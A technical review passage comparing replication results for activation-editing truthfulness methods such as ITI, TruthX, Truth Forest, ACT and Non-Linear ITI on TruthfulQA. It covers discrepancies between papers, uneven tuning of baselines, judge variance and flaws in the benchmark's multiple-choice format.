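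The FACTOR results are less favourable. In the original paper, TruthX changed the chat model's scores on this benchmark by about a point or less. Here it lowered the base model's score on news by 8.5 points, or about 88 of 1,036 passages, which is far too many to be chance. It raised the score on Wikipedia passages by 3.6 points, although the paper's text gives the increase as five points. Adding TruthX to the fine-tuned model similarly lowered the news score by 9.5 points and raised the Wikipedia score by 2.6. Hu and colleagues suggest that TruthX may have overfitted to its question-answering data.

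Their table also lists ITI and Truth Forest, which they say they replicated from openly available models and outputs. But the ITI scores on MC1, MC2, MC3 and both FACTOR subsets match those in the TruthX paper, as does Truth Forest's MC1 score of 36.7. These rows add no new evidence, whether the team reran the models or copied the numbers, because scoring the same released model twice should give the same result.

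Hu and colleagues also list the ITI row under the wrong model, LLaMA-7B. The released ITI model is a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Zhang and colleagues scored at 34.64 both with and without ITI. ITI appears to gain 11 points in Hu and colleagues' table because LLaMA-7B scores 23.62 without an edit.

### Gains that disappeared on the chat model

*TruthFlow* is the most serious challenge to the multiple-choice results of TruthX and Non-Linear ITI. It tests both methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the model that both original papers used.

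| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Original paper | *TruthFlow* paper |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Linear ITI, MC1 | 33.5 → 50.2 | 32.0 → 31.3 |
| Non-Linear ITI, True\*Info | Not tested | 44.6 → 38.3 |
| TruthX, MC1 | 34.6 → 54.2 | 32.0 → 31.5 |
| TruthX, True\*Info | 31.9 → 65.5 | 44.6 → 49.5 |

On MC1, the unedited model answered 131 of the 409 test questions correctly, TruthX 129 and Non-Linear ITI 128. The two methods therefore did worse than the unedited model by two or three questions, compared with earlier gains of 17 and 20 points. The REAL paper lists the same TruthX score for this model, 31.5%, but one of the two papers may have copied the figure from the other.

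TruthX improved the model's written answers. True\*Info rose by five points, and the share of answers closer to a true reference than to a false one rose by 11 points to 58.4%, slightly higher than TruthFlow's own 58.0%.

Different prompts may explain part of the discrepancy. Hu and colleagues used TruthfulQA's standard prompt, which includes six example questions. TruthFlow used a short instruction to answer concisely, with no examples. An edit developed for one prompt may not work well with another.

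Editing strength is another possible cause. Zhang and colleagues used a strength of 4.5 for multiple choice and 1.0 for written answers. If TruthFlow used 1.0 for both, its MC1 of 31.5 for TruthX may be the score that the original paper left out. Running TruthX at both strengths with both prompts would settle this and take little compute.

The amount of training data could also affect Non-Linear ITI's results. TruthFlow's training set keeps one true and one false answer for each of 408 questions, or 816 answers, while half of TruthfulQA normally provides about 3,000. If Non-Linear ITI had to use the same reduced set, its neural probes would have been much more likely to overfit.

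These tests also supply something that Samsung's researchers left out, which is how Non-Linear ITI affects written answers. The table shows True\*Info.

| Model | No edit | ITI | Non-Linear ITI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 44.6 | 43.1 | 38.3 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 52.8 | 47.4 | 53.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 48.0 | 49.3 | 49.5 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 74.4 | 71.1 | 71.0 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | 70.0 | 64.3 | 65.0 |
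| Gemma 2 9B | 58.3 | 61.5 | 49.0 |

ITI and Non-Linear ITI each made four of the six models worse. On average, ITI lowered the score by about two points and Non-Linear ITI by almost four. Non-Linear ITI scored higher than ITI on MC1 in four models, but its largest lead was 1.5 points, or six questions. In Samsung's own experiments, its largest lead was 14 points.

### Truth Forest, TruthX and ACT on Llama 3

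Liao and colleagues compared three of the variants with ITI on a newer model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using two-fold cross-validation.

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | True\*Info (%) | Info (%) | MC1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 62.0 | 89.2 | 39.1 |
| Examples in the prompt | 66.4 | 98.4 | 41.4 |
| ITI | 69.0 | 86.4 | 41.1 |
| Truth Forest | 73.2 | 89.3 | 41.5 |
| TruthX | 64.9 | 90.3 | 42.8 |
| ACT | 72.6 | 91.2 | 42.2 |

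Truth Forest and ACT beat ITI on written answers here, but by less than in their own papers. Truth Forest leads by 4.2 points instead of 8.1, and ACT by 3.6 instead of 12.4. Each score reportedly comes from several rounds, but the paper gives no measure of spread. ITI's True\*Info varied by about five points between runs in its original tests, so these leads are encouraging but could be partly luck.

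In tests by Liao and colleagues, TruthX scored four points below ITI on True\*Info and did worse than putting examples in the prompt. This may be due more to the difficulty of reproducing TruthX than to the method itself. TruthX came out before Llama 3, and ICTNLP's repository lists no script for training a new autoencoder, so Liao and colleagues presumably had to write or adapt the training code. The TruthFlow team left TruthX out of their tests on other models because they had no code to train it.

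TruthX has the highest MC1 score of the three variants, but its lead over ITI is only 1.7 points (about 14 of the 817 questions), compared with 20 points in its own paper.

Liao and colleagues also report that ACT runs more slowly than QRAE, which they say has modest overhead. ACT added only 2% to the running time in its designers' test, so the difference probably comes from the software around ACT.

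### ITI on newer models

A method's lead over ITI means little if ITI does no better than the unedited model. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ITI raised True\*Info by 7.0 points in the QRAE paper but by only 1.4 in the *TruthFlow* paper. The unedited model scored 62.0 in one and 48.0 in the other.

*A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) reports a third test on this model, in which ITI made the answers slightly worse. Sun reimplemented ITI and counted an answer as a success only if it was both true and informative. The model succeeded on 59 of 100 questions without editing and on 56 with ITI at the best of three strengths. (The paper's table prints the change as −2.0 instead of −3.0.) With ITI, more answers were true but fewer were informative.

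With so few questions, the result is weak evidence about whether ITI helps. Sun calculates that a test on all 817 questions could reliably detect a difference of 4.8 points. With 100 questions, the difference would have to be about 14 points. In the same study, asking the model to critique and revise its answers gained 12 points on 100 questions but only 3.1 on the full set. Sun tried ITI at strengths of 0.5, 1 and 5. If these are in the same units as the 15 to 20 that Li and colleagues recommend, the edit was probably too weak to show what ITI can do.

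Sun also gives a reason to distrust small differences in any of these tables. Two judges scored the same written answers from an unedited model and from a model with a small trained add-on. One judge, using its default prompt, scored the model with the add-on one point higher than the unedited model, while the other scored it 21 points lower.

In *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026), ITI raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's scores only slightly when GPT-5.1 judged its answers. Truthfulness was 56.4 without an edit and 57.6 with ITI. Informativeness was only 25.6 and 27.8, although other teams had found about 80% to 90% of this model's answers informative. GPT-5.1 scored each answer between 0 and 1, so it may have given low scores to short answers that a yes-or-no judge would accept.

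Results from other papers are just as hard to compare. *Probe-Free Low-Rank Activation Intervention* (2025) reports that its method scores 31.5 on True\*Info with LLaMA-7B, beating ITI. In the original ITI paper, ITI scored 42.3 on that model. The unedited model scored about nine points lower in the newer paper, so comparing 31.5 with 42.3 doesn't show which method is better.

ITI can still compete with some newer methods. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* reports a True\*Info score of 57.0 for ITI on Qwen2.5-14B, compared with 53.3 to 55.8 for three more recent steering methods. The paper's table calls for some caution because two of those methods have the same True\*Info, truthfulness and informativeness scores on Gemma-2-2B as on Llama-3-8B, which looks like a copying error.

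*TruthFlow* provides the clearest evidence against using ITI for general questions. It had Llama 3 write answers to questions from three other datasets, a test missing from the papers on ITI and the four variants.

| Dataset | True, no edit (%) | True, ITI (%) | True\*Info, no edit (%) | True\*Info, ITI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 36.7 | 25.8 | 33.9 | 16.1 |
| Natural Questions | 57.8 | 49.2 | 50.4 | 38.1 |
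| TriviaQA | 64.0 | 58.6 | 55.4 | 46.9 |

ITI made the answers less truthful and less informative on all three datasets. Li and colleagues had found small gains on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, but their model only had to choose between given answers. An edit learned from popular misconceptions may push the model to deny or avoid claims, which doesn't help when a question asks for a name or date.

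The comparison may be somewhat unfair to ITI. The TruthFlow paper reduces its own method's strength from 4.3 to between 0.5 and 1.5 for these datasets and doesn't report a similar adjustment for ITI. On HaluEval, the judge's prompt contained all three methods' answers, with ITI's always last, so the order could have influenced the scores. The order can't explain the losses on the other two datasets, where the judge scored each answer separately.

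### Whose method gets the tuning

A team that proposes a new method has a strong incentive to make it work and much less reason to improve a rival's. Even honest researchers look for a bug or try other settings when their own method does badly, while a baseline's poor result can look like a finding.

Hu and colleagues tracked TruthfulQA scores during fine-tuning and reported the checkpoints with the highest MC1 and MC2. Their main result for fine-tuning combined with TruthX has the same three multiple-choice scores as the checkpoint with the highest MC2. The combination beat TruthX alone, which involved no choice of checkpoint, by 0.7 points on MC1, or six questions. That lead could easily come from picking the best checkpoint on the test questions.

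The *TruthFlow* paper lists separate settings for its own method on each of the six models but none for ITI or Non-Linear ITI.

ITI's MC1 gains on Llama-2-7B-Chat depend heavily on who runs the method. All five comparisons come from papers that propose a competing method.

| Paper | No edit | ITI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Householder Pseudo-Rotation | 29.6 | 33.7 | +4.2 |
| Non-Linear ITI | 33.5 | 36.4 | +2.8 |
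| Spectral editing | 37.0 | 37.0 | +0.1 |
| TruthX | 34.6 | 34.6 | 0.0 |
| TruthFlow | 32.0 | 30.8 | −1.2 |

The test questions differ somewhat, and two of the papers used only half of TruthfulQA, so part of this spread is noise. But the spread is more than five points, which is larger than the gain ITI's original paper reported on LLaMA-7B. The results agree more closely on Llama 3, where ITI gained 3.4 points in Pham and Nguyen's tests, 2.7 in the *TruthFlow* paper and 2.0 in the QRAE paper. This small MC1 gain is therefore one of the better-replicated results in this literature.

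Samsung's team reported a score of 50 for Non-Linear ITI, but *TruthFlow* reports 31 on the same model and metric. The original score could be too high, the method could be fragile, or the new implementation could have a bug. *TruthFlow* doesn't explain the gap, so its result is a good reason to doubt Samsung's but not enough to overturn it. A simple safeguard would be to reproduce a rival's published score before changing the set-up.

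### When an edit for style damages truthfulness

In *StyliTruth*, Shen, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that edits that make a chatbot write in a particular style can also make its answers much less truthful. They had Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat answer TruthfulQA questions in the style of Shakespeare, and a Chinese translation of the questions in the style of the classic novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*.

They attribute this to some attention heads carrying information about both style and truth. They computed a mean difference for each property in every head and measured how closely the two directions aligned. The directions overlapped more in heads sensitive to both properties than in other heads, by about 0.6 standard deviations. Moving such a head's activations toward Shakespearean style therefore also moves them along the truthful direction, possibly the wrong way.

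To make the two edits orthogonal, as in *Balancing Stylization and Truth via Disentangled Representation Steering*, they take the top $K$ directions of the style differences in each shared head, as the columns of a matrix $V_s$, and remove them from the truth differences $\Delta A_t$:

$$\widetilde{\Delta A}_t = \Delta A_t\,(I - V_s V_s^{\top})$$

They then compute the truth edit from what remains.

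The results for the Chinese questions show how much is lost with each way of combining the edits. The style score is the product of ratings for style, preserved meaning and fluency.

| Edit | True and informative (%) | Style score |
|---|---|---|
| None (zero dimensions) | 68.1 | 0.004 |
| ITI baseline | 9.7 | 0.077 |
| Style edit only | 33.1 | 0.123 |
| Style edit, then truth edit in a second pass | 34.7 | 0.016 |
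| Both together, not separated | 31.9 | 0.110 |
| Both together, separated | 50.0 | 0.155 |

Applying a truth edit in a second pass recovered less than two percentage points of truthfulness and removed nearly all of the style. As with TruthX's reversed edit, the truthful direction seems to point partly toward sober prose, so a truth edit will tend to weaken any distinctive voice.

Separating the edits helped a great deal, but the answers were still far less truthful than without any edit. With no style edit, changing the strength of the truth edit made little difference to the share of true and informative answers, so the truth edit was mostly repairing damage from the style edit.

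Shen and colleagues argue that removing $K$ style directions loses very little information about truth, because the expected loss is about $K/d$, where $d$ is the size of the activation, and $K$ is much smaller than $d$. But their best setting is $K = 64$, and each head in this model outputs 128 numbers, so their formula implies that the method discards about half of the truth information in the shared heads. With $K = 16$, the expected loss would be an eighth, and the truthfulness score is almost the same, at 48.6%.

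The main scores are all multiples of 1/72, so the test probably used only 72 questions. The fall from 68% to 10% is much too large to be chance, but many smaller differences could be. The ITI baseline is also unclear. The paper describes it as using a preference objective, which is not part of ITI, and the baseline's high style ratings suggest that it was steering toward the style rather than truth. These results don't directly test Truth Forest, Non-Linear ITI, TruthX or ACT, although all four use the same kind of true and false answers as ITI and could have the same conflict with style.

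### What is wrong with the multiple-choice questions

TruthfulQA was designed for written answers, and several of its reference answers say the same thing in different words to help judges recognise many possible replies. This is a weakness when the same references are used as the options in a test with only one correct answer.

TurnTrout estimated that a decision tree could score 79.6% without seeing the question by combining two tricks. This was a theoretical estimate from 256 questions. The first trick is to rule out any option that implies another option. For example, if Jesus turned water into wine, then water can be turned into wine, so the first claim can't be the only correct option. The second trick is to pick the odd one out, because several false options are often variations on one misconception. A working version, which used a language model to apply the tricks, scored 66.6%,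 still about three times as high as random guessing.

Both tricks require seeing all the options together. *New improved multiple choice truthfulqa* explains that the original MC1 scores each answer separately, but many people now show a model the full list and ask it to choose. The papers on ITI and its variants use the original scoring, so an edited model never sees the options together and can't look for the odd one out. This flaw therefore doesn't explain the methods' gains.

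The repeated answers can still distort MC2, because every phrasing adds its probability to the total. If a question has two versions of one true claim and three versions of one false claim, and the model assigns all five the same probability, its MC2 is 40%. The score would be 50% with one version of each claim.

The more serious problem for activation editing is that an edit fitted on one half of the benchmark can pick up the wording of true answers and score higher on the other half as a result. According to *Judging by the cover*, true answers are slightly longer and more hedged than false ones, and they open with a negation more often. MC1 and MC2 add up the log probabilities of an answer's tokens, which puts longer answers at a disadvantage. An edit that makes hedged wording more probable would reduce this disadvantage without changing which claims the model treats as true.

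The two-option version, which Owain Evans, James Chua and Steph Lin released in January 2025, pairs one true answer with one false answer, so there is no odd one out. *Truth Neurons* (2025), which studies individual neurons related to truthfulness, switched to this version because of the decision-tree result. It shows the options in random order and asks the model to reply with just A or B.

This doesn't remove the cues in the wording. If 25% of true answers and 6% of false ones open with a negation, and the two openings are independent, a rule could be right about 60% of the time by picking the option that opens with a negation and guessing when both or neither do. But replying with a letter would make the test more informative for activation edits. An edit can help a model that assigns probabilities to whole sentences just by making cautious words more likely. If the model only has to produce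 a letter, the edit must change which answer it selects, although that selection could still depend on wording.

### Which claims depend on multiple choice

Of the four variants, Non-Linear ITI has the evidence most vulnerable to any flaws in TruthfulQA's answer options. Samsung's only TruthfulQA results for it are MC1 and MC2 scores, which depend on those options. The only gains that don't are the smaller ones on ARC, MMLU and OpenBookQA.

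Some of TruthX's results come from the affected scores. These include its MC1 of 54.2 and most of the evidence that its separate components matter, such as the test of editing in the semantic space and the experiments across models. Its improvement in written answers doesn't come from those scores, and other teams also found some of that improvement in their tests.

The main claims for Truth Forest and ACT concern written answers and barely depend on multiple choice, since both methods only tied with ITI on MC1 in their own papers. But they learned their directions from the same TruthfulQA reference answers, so a model could still score better by imitating the style of the true ones. A stronger test would train the edit on one dataset and judge written answers on another, as *TruthFlow* did with ITI.
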